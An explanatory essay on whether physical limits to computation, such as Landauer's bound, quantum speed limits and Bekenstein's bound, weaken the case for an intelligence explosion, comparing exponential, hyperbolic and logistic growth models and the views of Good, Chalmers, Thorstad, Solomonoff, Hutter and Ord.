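# Physical Limits on Computation and the Pace of an Intelligence Explosion

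## The intelligence explosion argument and the objection from physical limits

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, caused by AI improving AI. The idea goes back at least to the late 1950s. A common objection is that computers need energy, give off heat and consist of atoms, and physical laws put limits on all of this. An often-cited example is Landauer's bound, the minimum heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. It is hard to dispute that such limits prevent growth that depends on computers from continuing forever. Whether this counts against an intelligence explosion depends on how high the limits are and how growth proceeds before it reaches them.

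### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from the statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose that someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
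3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good would not speculate about how the later machines might work ("who am I to guess what principles they will devise?") but did expect the first of them by 2000. Infinity does not appear in any step of his argument. The conclusion is that machines leave people far behind, which would still be true if the process stopped at some enormous but finite level.

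In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructed the argument premise by premise and identified the premise it most depends on. This premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Without it, improvement can level off. If a 10% gain in one generation of machines led to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would be about 21%, however many generations followed. Chalmers still finds the thesis plausible, and adds that it need not hold forever. A hundred steps, for example, would be enough if together they reached superintelligence, meaning a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

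### Three kinds of growth

Good's argument gives no timetable, so writers mostly use one of three curves to supply one. In the tables below, the level starts at 1, and the formulas give the growth per year at level x.

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and therefore a constant doubling time. With one doubling a year the formula is 0.69x.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
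| Level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

Exponential growth can be slow. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that a quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Doubling every two years would produce the same increase in twenty years.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the level, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Chalmers quotes a 1996 example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six more months, and so on. A smooth curve through those points grows at a rate of x²/4 per year, where x is the speed as a multiple of its starting value.

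| Year | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | infinite |

The formula allows infinitely many doublings within four years, at which point it breaks down. According to Thorstad, hyperbolic curves are the most common model of an intelligence explosion. His example is a 2014 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence heads for infinity at the 18-month mark. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, but by 17.9 months the level is already a thousand times what it was at the start.

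World population once followed such a curve. In 1960, when population was doubling about every 30 years, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 24 historical estimates. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) recounts that, under their formula, the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025, and the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the margin of error was five and a half years either way, but the curve was serious. It stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, a historian told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Growth then fell below what the curve predicted. A little over 8 billion people were alive on the predicted day, and the UN (2024) expects the population to peak at around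 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve. It is nearly exponential at first and levels off at a maximum, here 1,000. The growth rate at level x is 0.69x(1 − x/1,000).

| Year | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 4 | 31 | 204 | 506 | 804 | 970 | 999 |

After five years, the logistic curve has reached 31 and the exponential curve 32. With any realistic amount of noise, someone with only those five years of data could not tell which curve the data followed.

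The maximum in the last table is a ceiling, an upper bound on the level a quantity can ever reach. Headroom is the factor by which the quantity can grow before it reaches its ceiling. In the table, headroom falls from 1,000 at the start to about 2 by year 10. A pace limit, by contrast, is anything that bounds how fast a quantity can grow, whatever level it finally reaches.

Headroom in computing can be so large that people measure it in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. Computation is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the multiplication of two numbers inside a chip. Better software gets more out of each FLOP, so effective compute weights computation by the efficiency of the software. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the FLOP, effective compute has doubled on unchanged hardware. *How quick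 and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that effective compute for training AI systems has recently risen about tenfold a year, so an order of magnitude is roughly a year of progress at that rate.

### The argument from physical constraints

Thorstad's target is what the paper calls the singularity hypothesis. ("Singularity" has several senses; this one is close to Good's explosion, with the added claim that accelerating growth lasts long enough to cause a break in human history.) One short section of the paper makes the case from physics, and it runs roughly like this:

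1. Rapid growth processes in nature come to a halt partly because they meet physical constraints, that is, finite resources and physical laws.
2. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, met both kinds: heat and the cost of factories on one side, transistors approaching the size of atoms on the other.
3. Any viable path to better AI will "eventually run up against resource constraints and laws of physics" as well, in ways that are not easy to overcome.
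4. New resources or methods may get round some of these constraints, but finding them takes time.
5. So growth will slow, at least during the search and perhaps after it.

The generalisation in the first premise is sound as far as it goes, but population is an awkward case for it because growth slowed without food or room running out. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This gives sceptics some general support, since it shows a hyperbolic trend ending for reasons that nobody had put in the model, but it doesn't support the view that physics ends such trends.

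Moore's law is a better precedent because the constraints there were physical. But it concerns a single technology, and extending it to "any viable path" is an argument by analogy. Chalmers defends the intelligence explosion but accepts most of the third premise. Most feedback loops in nature "run out of steam" for lack of resources such as energy, Chalmers writes, and the same could happen here. The disagreement is over when that would happen. Chalmers thinks it likely that foreseeable energy supplies will last for many generations of machines more intelligent than any human, and that such machines will find further ways to exploit energy. Thorstad's argument includes no figure that would settle when the limit would be reached.

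Thorstad does not need the argument from physical limits to settle the question. It is one of five reasons for doubt in his paper. The others are that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that single bottlenecks can hold up a whole process, and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad states outright that the five do not make the singularity hypothesis physically impossible. He uses them to place a burden of proof on its advocates, and he argues in the rest of the paper that Chalmers and Bostrom have not met it. Physical limits can add to that burden even if we can't say when, or at what level, they would take effect, but it is a mistake to use them on their own as a refutation.

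### Two conclusions from one argument

"Eventually" gives no date, and "growth will slow" gives no level. A reader can therefore come away with either of two quite different claims:

- **Claim A:** there is a level that intelligence cannot pass.
- **Claim B:** growth will slow before machines are far beyond humans.

Two published summaries of Thorstad's paper describe its conclusion differently. *Summary*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes AI as meeting "intractable limitations", which is stronger than Thorstad's own wording and suggests a maximum level that AI cannot pass. Riley Harris's *Summary*, a digest for the Global Priorities Institute, says instead that constraints may "limit the rate of progress", which is a claim about pace. Read strictly, Thorstad's conclusion amounts to neither claim. Growth can slow forever and still pass every level, as a logarithm does, and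 it can slow only after machines have far surpassed humans.

Four imaginary worlds show that some of the claims can be true while others are false. In each world, a single number measures intelligence (an assumption Thorstad and Chalmers both grant for the sake of argument), machines are at the human level, 1, in year 0, and "far beyond humans" means 1,000. Thorstad reports two to three orders of magnitude as one minimum target among proponents, and 1,000 is at the top of that range.

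| World | A true? | B true? | Level in year 10 | Level in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling: growth starts at one doubling a year and levels off at 3 | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| High ceiling: growth starts the same way and levels off at a billion | Yes | No | 1,024 | 1 billion |
| Endless slow climb: intelligence gains one human level every ten years | No | Yes | 2 | 11 |
| Endless doubling: one doubling a year for ever | No | No | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ |

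A does not entail B, because the high-ceiling world has a firm limit, yet by the time machines there pass 1,000, the ceiling has reduced their growth rate by only one part in a million. B does not entail A either, because in the slow climb machines can eventually reach any level, even though their growth rate drops from 10% a year to under 1% within a century and they need almost ten thousand years to reach 1,000.

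The last two rows probably don't describe our world. Chalmers argues that self-improvement cannot continue indefinitely if current physics is right, or even if energy is finite. Claim A would then be true, but B would remain open. Besides stopping at a ceiling of 3 or exploding, growth could slowly approach a very high ceiling, which would make both claims true for unrelated reasons. This is a more serious possibility than the low ceiling in the table.

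The claims therefore need different evidence. Past slowdowns cannot establish Claim A, because it covers every machine anyone could ever build, and the next design might escape whatever held back the last. Establishing it requires a law of nature that applies to all designs, plus some reason to believe that intelligence depends on the quantity the law restricts. Claim A does not depend on how high the ceiling is.

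The height of the ceiling matters a great deal for B, at least if a ceiling is supposed to cause the slowdown. Its defenders must measure the headroom and show that it is small. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits, and it would be odd if evolution had stopped just short of them. Sceptics can make a stronger case by pointing to a nearer ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) says that an optimal silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and an explosion might then level off well below the limits of intelligence itself. These possibilities still need numerical estimates, and whether B succeeds depends on them.

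Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, an essay from a research organisation that takes an intelligence explosion seriously, allows that diminishing returns or regulation could also slow progress long before it reaches those limits. Evidence for such a slowdown would have to come from how much harder each further improvement is to find and how long it takes to build chip factories and power stations, neither of which depends on Landauer's bound.

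## What a finite ceiling refutes: the infinite singularity

In some models of self-improving AI, growth speeds up so much that a quantity passes every finite level before some finite date. Any finite ceiling, however high, rules out this kind of infinite singularity. This does little to weaken the case for an intelligence explosion, because hardly anyone who makes that case expects a literal infinity.

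### How to tell whether growth reaches infinity

Let A be the level of some quantity, such as computing speed, and let f(A) be how fast it grows when it is at that level. A small rise dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed of the car. Adding up all the small rises between the starting level A₀ and infinity gives the total time:

T = ∫ dA/f(A), with A running from A₀ to ∞

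If T is finite and f(A) stays above zero as A increases, the quantity has an infinite singularity at time T. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the finiteness of this integral the blow-up condition.

Exponential growth fails the test, because if every doubling takes a year, reaching infinity takes infinitely many years. Hyperbolic growth passes it. For the curve in the previous section, which grows at A²/4 per year from a level of 1, the integral is exactly four years. Growth faster than exponential always reaches infinity in a finite time when f(A) is a power of A, but Ord points out that this isn't true in general. When f(A) is A log A, the doubling time keeps shrinking, yet the total time for all the doublings is still infinite. The table starts each curve at a level of 2 and uses natural logarithms.

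| Growth per year, f(A) | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach a trillion | Years to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 26.9 | never |
| A log A | 2.3 | 3.7 | never |
| A (log A)² | 1.30 | 1.41 | 1.44 |
| A² | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Measurements can't fill in the last column. Growth from one finite level to another takes a finite time, so growth observed between 2 and a trillion has no bearing on whether T is finite. That depends entirely on growth beyond the highest level observed so far. An infinite singularity is therefore a claim about growth without end, which is very hard to confirm, but a finite ceiling is enough to refute it.

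### Solomonoff's model

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff seems to have been the first to apply this kind of growth to self-improving AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the observation that the price of computing halved about every four years. Computer scientists were responsible for that, so artificial computer scientists ought to make the price fall faster. Two equations express the idea:

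- **dc/dt = Rx.** Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and R is the yearly spending on artificial members. The computing power that a dollar buys is x. Both c and x start at 1.
- **d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c.** The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. The constant 0.173 makes the price halve every four years when c is 1.

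Together they give dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R. Because of the c² term, c becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has. In that case, c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. At R = 0.1 it takes about 11 years, and at R = 0.01 about 21 and a half, so cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred lengthens the time by less than a factor of five.

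Solomonoff did not believe that growth would become infinite. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations stop being valid as they approach that point. He thought the weak assumption was the continued fall in the price of computing, which had so far depended on a series of radically new technologies. His own forecast used R = 0.1 and was finite. He thought it very likely that the community would grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

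In Solomonoff's equations, c reaches 100 only about six weeks before the infinite point, and by then a dollar has to buy nearly 9,000 times as much computing as at the start. Any ceiling on computing per dollar rules out the infinity, but it could rule out his forecast too only if it were less than about four orders of magnitude above the starting level.

Yudkowsky's doubling series, from the previous section, is a simpler version of the same argument. It leaves out money and assumes that faster computers make researchers faster. After n doublings, 4/2ⁿ years remain of the series' four, which is always enough time for infinitely many more doublings.

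### Why any finite ceiling is enough

An infinite singularity requires a quantity to pass every finite level, so any finite ceiling on that quantity rules it out. This holds whether the ceiling is a thousand times the present level or 10¹⁰⁰ times, and whether growth stops abruptly or slows gradually as it nears the ceiling.

The doubling series gives an idea of how much, or how little, the ceiling takes away. Suppose that computing speed can rise by a factor of 1,024, which is ten doublings. The series then stops with about 34 hours of its four years left. If speed can rise by a factor of about a billion, or thirty doublings, the series stops with roughly an eighth of a second left. Either ceiling cancels infinitely many doublings, but all of them were due in that final sliver of time. (Nobody can design and build a computer in an eighth of a second, so a real process would fall behind the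 series long before then. That is a limit on pace, and it would apply even if there were no ceiling.)

The proof needs a ceiling to exist, and mathematics alone can't supply one. There is no contradiction, for example, in a Zeno machine, an imaginary computer that takes one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter writes that some physical theories, taken in isolation, even allow infinite computation in a finite time, but that modern physics as a whole puts severe barriers in the way.

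### Who expects the infinity

Part of the trouble is the word "singularity", which in mathematics often does refer to a point where something becomes infinite. Chalmers separates three senses of it:

- **Loose:** technological change gets faster and faster, with unpredictable consequences.
- **Moderate:** an intelligence explosion happens through Good's mechanism, with or without anything going to infinity.
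- **Very strict:** speed and intelligence both go to infinity.

Chalmers takes the moderate sense as the core one and uses it throughout. He illustrates the strict sense with machines that each need two years of their own subjective time to build a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Infinitely many generations would fit into four ordinary years, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level. He concedes that physics rules this out, but thinks that speed and intelligence might still be pushed to the physical limits.

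Hutter uses "intelligence explosion" for the moderate idea and "intelligence singularity" for the strict one, infinite intelligence in finite time. He thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent the singularity. But he argues that present computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would be a reasonable approximation to a singularity. This makes more sense as a guess about what the change would be like for anyone watching than as mathematics, since a very large number is no nearer to infinity than a small one.

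The writers who popularized the word "singularity" mostly reject the infinity too. Vernor Vinge, the novelist who introduced the term, told a conference that a singularity is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite" (slides in Vinge 2005, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*). He meant a point where the rules change profoundly. According to Ord, the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the A log A equation to the hyperbolic ones because it avoids the infinity, and he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

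In a mailing-list post titled *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the doubling series as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument for it. He wrote that the scenario was not plausible, partly because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. But he did not expect slower progress. He called the series a pessimistic projection because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed.

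More recent work uses the word just as loosely. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers including Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that people now say "singularity" for any rapid takeoff, even one whose equations contain no infinity. They expect frictions in finite systems to bend growth into an S-curve far before any infinite point. (Their claim that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity is slightly too narrow, because A (log A)² in the table above also leads to one without being a hyperbola.) Ord, whose paper is largely about the conditions for an infinite singularity, is not sure that anyone in the field believes one will happen.

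Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of the term. The last is "infinite progress", which few people, if any, find plausible, and Sandberg names the physicist Frank Tipler as a possible exception. Under Tipler's Omega Point theory, the universe eventually collapses, and life processes an infinite amount of information before the end. Tipler means this literally. A post on the science writer John Horgan's website, *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, presents his argument that future life must "diverge in intelligence" to survive, with nearly all the computation taking place when the universe is smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than any atomic nucleus. Tipler (2012), in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, even says that the known laws of physics require the singularity to occur.

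That is a real infinite singularity, since it happens within a finite physical time. Sandberg observes that the inhabitants would never experience reaching it, because they would have infinitely many thoughts first. A sceptic can't refute Tipler by citing a finite ceiling, because his theory denies that there is one. The sceptic would have to argue about cosmology, where the theory is weak. It needs a universe that collapses, but astronomers have found since the late 1990s that the expansion of ours is speeding up. An event at the end of the universe also has very little to do with AI systems improving AI systems over a few years.

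The objection that nothing can grow to infinity applies to a version of the intelligence explosion that almost nobody defends. Good did not defend it. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay on the website of the technology think tank IEET, says his idea had more to do with how the explosion begins than with how far it goes. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led people to assume a mathematical singularity and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

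Economists have sometimes done something similar with equations. Sandberg quotes a 2007 paper on growth theory that rejects as implausible any equation in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date in the future or starts from zero at a finite date in the past. If knowledge X grows at a speed of gXᵠ, where g is a constant, the first happens when the exponent φ is above 1 and the second when it is below 1, which leaves only φ = 1, exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a simple model does not need to hold for all time. A curve with an impossible endpoint can still fit the present and the near future well, as von Foerster's population curve did for some decades, until a factor outside the model takes over. This seems right, because rejecting every curve with an impossible endpoint would also mean rejecting exponential growth in a finite world.

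Because of the ceiling, people who use hyperbolic models can't treat the date in the formula as the date of anything real, and they should say up to what level they expect the curve to hold. The ceiling also conflicts with Chalmers's premise that each machine will lead to a better one. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit, and Chalmers answered that his definitions give every step a minimum size. If the premise holds for every machine in the series and every step has a minimum size, intelligence eventually passes every level. With a ceiling, the premise must therefore fail somewhere in the series. The argument is easy to repair, because its conclusion needs only enough steps to reach superintelligence.

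### Measures that become infinite harmlessly

Some measurable quantities can become infinite. For example, an AI system that fails at 10% of its tasks averages ten tasks per failure. If the failure rate drops by one percentage point a month, it reaches zero after ten months, and the number of tasks per failure becomes infinite.

| Month | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9.9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |
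| Tasks per failure | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | infinite |

The number of tasks per failure, A, grows at A²/100 per month, so it goes from 10 to infinity in exactly ten months. This meets the definition of an infinite singularity, with the same type of equation as the smooth version of Yudkowsky's series. Yet all that happens in month 10 is that the system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task.

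The example follows one of Ord's, which uses the mean time between failures. Many systems never quite reach 100% reliability, but Ord sees nothing impossible or paradoxical in one that does. He calls the result a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing escapes, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates.

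A widely used measure of AI progress is partly like this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates their "time horizon", which is roughly the length of the longest task they can complete, measured by how long a person would need for it. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task that METR tests, however long the task. METR could not measure this, since its longest tasks take people 16 hours. Ord points out that a model with an infinite time horizon might still be worse than people at learning on the job or at creative work. He also doubts that growth in measures of this sort could drive an explosion, because the quantity going to infinity is a duration rather than a speed.

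Hutter gives a chess version of the same puzzle. A program could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end of the game and choosing the best move. Give perfect play an intelligence of I = 1, and suppose that at time t, for t below 1, the best program has an intelligence of t. The programs then approach perfection at a steady rate, with no explosion. But if we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I) instead, the same programs score 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at the halfway point, 100 at t = 0.99, and infinite at t = 1. Tasks per failure is the same formula with reliability in place of I.

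Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural here, because a program at t + 0.001 plays only slightly better than one at t. On that view, the infinity is mathematically real but doesn't amount to an intelligence explosion. The choice of scale is less clear if the best player takes every prize, since a tiny advance near the top could then matter a great deal. Hutter allows that this could happen in a society of highly intelligent machines.

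Some changes of scale cannot create or remove an infinity. If a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm, and both reach infinity on the same date. In chess, for example, the Elo scale is essentially the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the same progress can look linear in Elo and exponential in odds. But if a program improved until it beat some fixed opponent every time, its odds of winning and its Elo advantage would become infinite together, while its win percentage would stay finite, at 100.

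A ceiling therefore rules out an infinite singularity in the quantity it bounds, and in any other quantity that can become infinite only if the bounded one does. Reliability, for example, cannot exceed 100%, but the number of tasks per failure becomes infinite exactly when reliability reaches 100%. By contrast, an infinite value for operations per second, stored bits or available energy would be a physical infinity.

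## What physics forbids a computer to do

Physics limits how many bits a computer can erase per joule, how many operations it can perform per second with a given amount of energy, how much information fits into a region of space, and how quickly a signal can cross that region. These limits apply to every computer design, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### Landauer's bound

To erase a bit is to set it to a standard value, say 0, whatever it was before. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this must release a minimum amount of heat. The derivation uses the definition of entropy and the second law of thermodynamics:

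1. The entropy of a system is k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states it could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
2. A bit that could equally well be 0 or 1 has W = 2. After erasure it is certainly 0, so W = 1, and its entropy has fallen from k ln 2 to zero.
3. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

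At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) gives a more physical version of the third step. The laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. It can go into another bit, which only moves it, or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

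A colder computer can erase a bit with less energy. At 4 kelvin the bound is 75 times lower than at room temperature, but a refrigerator needs energy to pump the heat into a warmer room. Even a perfect refrigerator needs enough to bring the total back to kT ln 2 at room temperature. The saving would be real in deep space, where the surroundings are at about 3 kelvin. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a superconducting memory bit that flips at −269°C using an estimated five times the minimum energy. Its claimed advantage over today's chips is a factor of a million, but cooling takes away much of that.

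The bound applies only to operations that lose information, so John von Neumann was wrong when he speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1, so its input can always be recovered from its output, and it has no minimum dissipation. Addition does lose information, because an answer of 4 could come from 2 + 2 or 1 + 3. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, loses about 1.19 bits on average if it discards its inputs and all four input combinations are equally likely. At room temperature, losing that much information dissipates at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

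### Reversible computing

Landauer's bound does not apply to a computer that never loses information. One gate that loses none is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and a second pass through the gate restores all three original values. Circuits of Toffoli gates can compute anything that ordinary circuits can.

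Landauer thought that a machine that kept a record of every step would soon fill its memory, and he gave up on the idea. His colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts. The computer runs the calculation forward, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backward, which clears the intermediate results by undoing the steps that produced them instead of erasing them. Bennett called this uncomputation.

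Computing without erasing anything roughly doubles the running time when memory is plentiful, and increases it further when memory is short. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) treats a computation as a chain of steps and limits how many checkpoints, or saved copies of the machine's state, can be held at once. With 128 checkpoints, a chain of 128 steps takes 255 moves, 128 forward and 127 back. With only eight checkpoints, 128 steps is the longest chain the machine can complete cleanly without erasing anything, and Bennett's later, memory-saving method needs 2,187 moves for it. One more checkpoint doubles the possible length but nearly triples the number of moves.

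Each move also gives off some heat unless it is infinitely slow. A wire warms up when its voltage changes, and more so when the change is faster. If a reversible move gives off more heat than an erasure, erasing everything produces the least heat. Otherwise a mixture is often best. In one of Thumann and Soloveichik's examples, a reversible move gives off one unit of heat, an erasure gives off eight, and the machine has four checkpoints. The best schedule for a long computation is nine reversible moves and one erasure for every four steps. This gives off 17 units of heat, compared with 36 for erasing after every step.

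According to *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on a tool that turns ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, the energy a reversible circuit uses per operation falls roughly in proportion to its speed. Ten chips running at a tenth of the speed would therefore do the same work in the same time for about a tenth of the energy. This suits AI, which already divides its work among many processors, but it requires buying ten times as many chips.

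Reversible logic could save energy long before chips get near Landauer's bound. In an ordinary circuit, charge can flow back to the power supply only along a conducting path, and *RENESIS* explains that no such path exists unless the circuit uncomputes its result. Without that path, the circuit loses the full energy of the switching event, which is far more than kT ln 2.

Reversible hardware is at an early stage. In August 2025 the London company Vaire Computing tested Ice River, a chip that combines reversible logic with a power supply that raises and lowers voltages gradually. It drew around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That is far less than the orders of magnitude that the theory allows. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had kept the logic on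 its first chip simple, with only adders and shift registers, and that the second would aim for competitive performance. Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. An outside expert quoted by Science News considers Vaire "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, while another thinks the technology will take a long time to become mainstream.

*Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes reversible logic that aims to use even less energy by storing bits in the spins of a quantum-dot array. With the losses assumed for a demonstrated device, a gate would use about 100 times kT ln 2 of energy at 4 kelvin. A design within reach of existing devices could use less than kT ln 2.

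### Energy limits speed

A bit has changed only when its new state is fully distinguishable from its old one. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least h/(4E) seconds to make such a change. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

Their simplest example shows where the formula comes from. A quantum system can be in a combination of several energies, and each part oscillates at a frequency equal to its energy divided by h. Suppose a system combines energies of 0 and 2E in equal parts, so that its average energy is E. The first part doesn't oscillate, while the second oscillates 2E/h times per second. After half a cycle of the second part, which takes h/4E, the combination is fully distinguishable from the original. After another half cycle,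 the system returns to its original state.

For a computation that runs through a long sequence of different states, the greatest possible rate is 2E/h, or about 3 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule. This is half the greatest rate for flipping back and forth between two states. A quantum bit with any noise in its state can't quite reach the Margolus–Levitin limit, according to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025).

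The energy in the Margolus–Levitin formula is energy that the computer holds but doesn't have to use up, so the formula can't be used to calculate how much electricity a computer must consume. Landauer's bound applies to energy lost as heat and doesn't limit speed.

In 1962 Hans Bremermann had proposed a limit of this kind based on mass. Putting E = Mc² into the quantum relation between energy and time gives a limit of Mc²/h bits per second, or about 10⁴⁷ for each gram. A computer with the mass of the Earth could then process about 10⁷⁵ bits per second. Bremermann pointed out that this is still small compared with the number of possible move sequences in chess.

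Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, found a mistake in applying this to a single processor that takes one step after another. For a heavy processor, the formula allows steps so short that light could not cross the machine in the time. Making the processor smaller would help, but below a size of about GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, it would collapse into a black hole. A heavier processor therefore has a shorter quantum minimum step time, h/Mc², but must also be larger, so signals take longer to cross it. The mass cancels when the two minimum times are multiplied, and the shortest possible step is about 10⁻⁴³ seconds for any mass. A serial processor therefore can't exceed about 10⁴³ steps per second, though more mass can still provide more processors.

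### Information in a region and signals across it

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory by thinking about black holes. When an object falls into a black hole, its entropy disappears from view, while the hole's entropy rises in proportion to its surface area. If a small object could hold unlimited information, dropping it in would lower the total entropy, violating the second law of thermodynamics. Bekenstein concluded that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light.

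A one-kilogram computer in a one-litre sphere could store at most about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole stores as much as its mass and radius allow. A one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres and could store about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, so squeezing a computer as far as possible lets signals cross it sooner but leaves it with much less memory.

The speed of light limits how quickly a step can get a result from elsewhere in the machine. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, or 6 centimetres in one clock cycle of a 5-gigahertz processor. Adding processors does not speed up a computation in which each step depends on the one before.

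This limit applies even to work that can be divided among processors, as David Fisher showed in 1988. In t steps, a processor can receive signals only from within a distance proportional to t, so in three-dimensional space the number of processors that can contribute to an answer grows as t³. Each takes at most t steps, so the total work is at most proportional to t⁴. Ignoring constant factors, a computation that needs a trillion steps on one processor therefore needs at least a thousand steps on any number of processors, or ten thousand if they all lie on a flat surface. Markov calls this one of the few reasonably tight limits in computing.

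### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied the limits to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. The speed calculation is short:

1. The energy of one kilogram is E = mc² = 1 × (2.998 × 10⁸)² = 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules.
2. The shortest time for one flip is h/4E, so the maximum rate is 4E/h.
3. This gives 4 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶ / (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

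Using the rate for long sequences would halve the answer to 2.7 × 10⁵⁰, and using Bremermann's formula would halve it again. Dividing the energy among more gates doesn't change the total, because each gate slows down in proportion.

Lloyd estimated the memory from the greatest entropy that this much energy could have in a litre, which corresponds to 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, eleven orders of magnitude below Bekenstein's bound. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times per second, or roughly ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine, so most of the work would have to run in parallel.

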